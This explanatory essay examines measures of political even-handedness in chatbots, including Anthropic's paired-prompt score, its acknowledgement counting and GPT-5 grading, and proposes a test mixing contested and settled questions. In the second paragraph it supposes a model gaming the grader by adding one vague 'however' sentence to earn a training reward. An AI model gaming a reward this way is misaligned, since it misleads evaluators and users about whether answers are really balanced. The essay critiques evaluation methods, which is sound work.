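If a chatbot writes equally strong cases for and against banning bottled water in separate answers, the pair would score well on Anthropic's main measure of even-handedness, but a person who asks only one of the questions reads only one case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, while only 35% of its answers acknowledged opposing views. Many of the prompts asked for persuasive essays or stories, where users may not want counterarguments, so leaving them out isn't always a failure. Still, the high score for even-handedness doesn't show that someone who asks a neutral question will hear both sides.

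Anthropic's grader counts acknowledgements by looking for qualifications such as "however" and "although", which a model can add without describing the other position properly. If a developer used this measure as a training reward, a model might earn the reward with one vague sentence at the end of an argument. DeepTRACE's rule has the same weakness.

Graders can also mistake a neutral tone for a fair answer. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, a check on 250 prompts found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

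On settled questions, a measure that rewards only similar treatment of both sides can reward inaccurate answers. Suppose one prompt asks for the evidence that vaccines cause autism and a paired prompt asks for the evidence that they don't. To answer both with equal depth and equally strong evidence, a model would have to exaggerate the first case or weaken the second. The companies' written rules call for accuracy as well as balance, so this measure can't show whether a model has followed both.

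A better test would mix neutral questions on contested subjects with settled questions that only sound contested. Specialists would list in advance the positions with serious support and how strong the evidence is for each. Graders would compare the answers with those lists, so adding "however" to every answer wouldn't improve a chatbot's score. If the test had ten questions of each kind, a chatbot would fail all ten settled ones by always presenting two equal sides, or all ten contested ones by always giving a single verdict.
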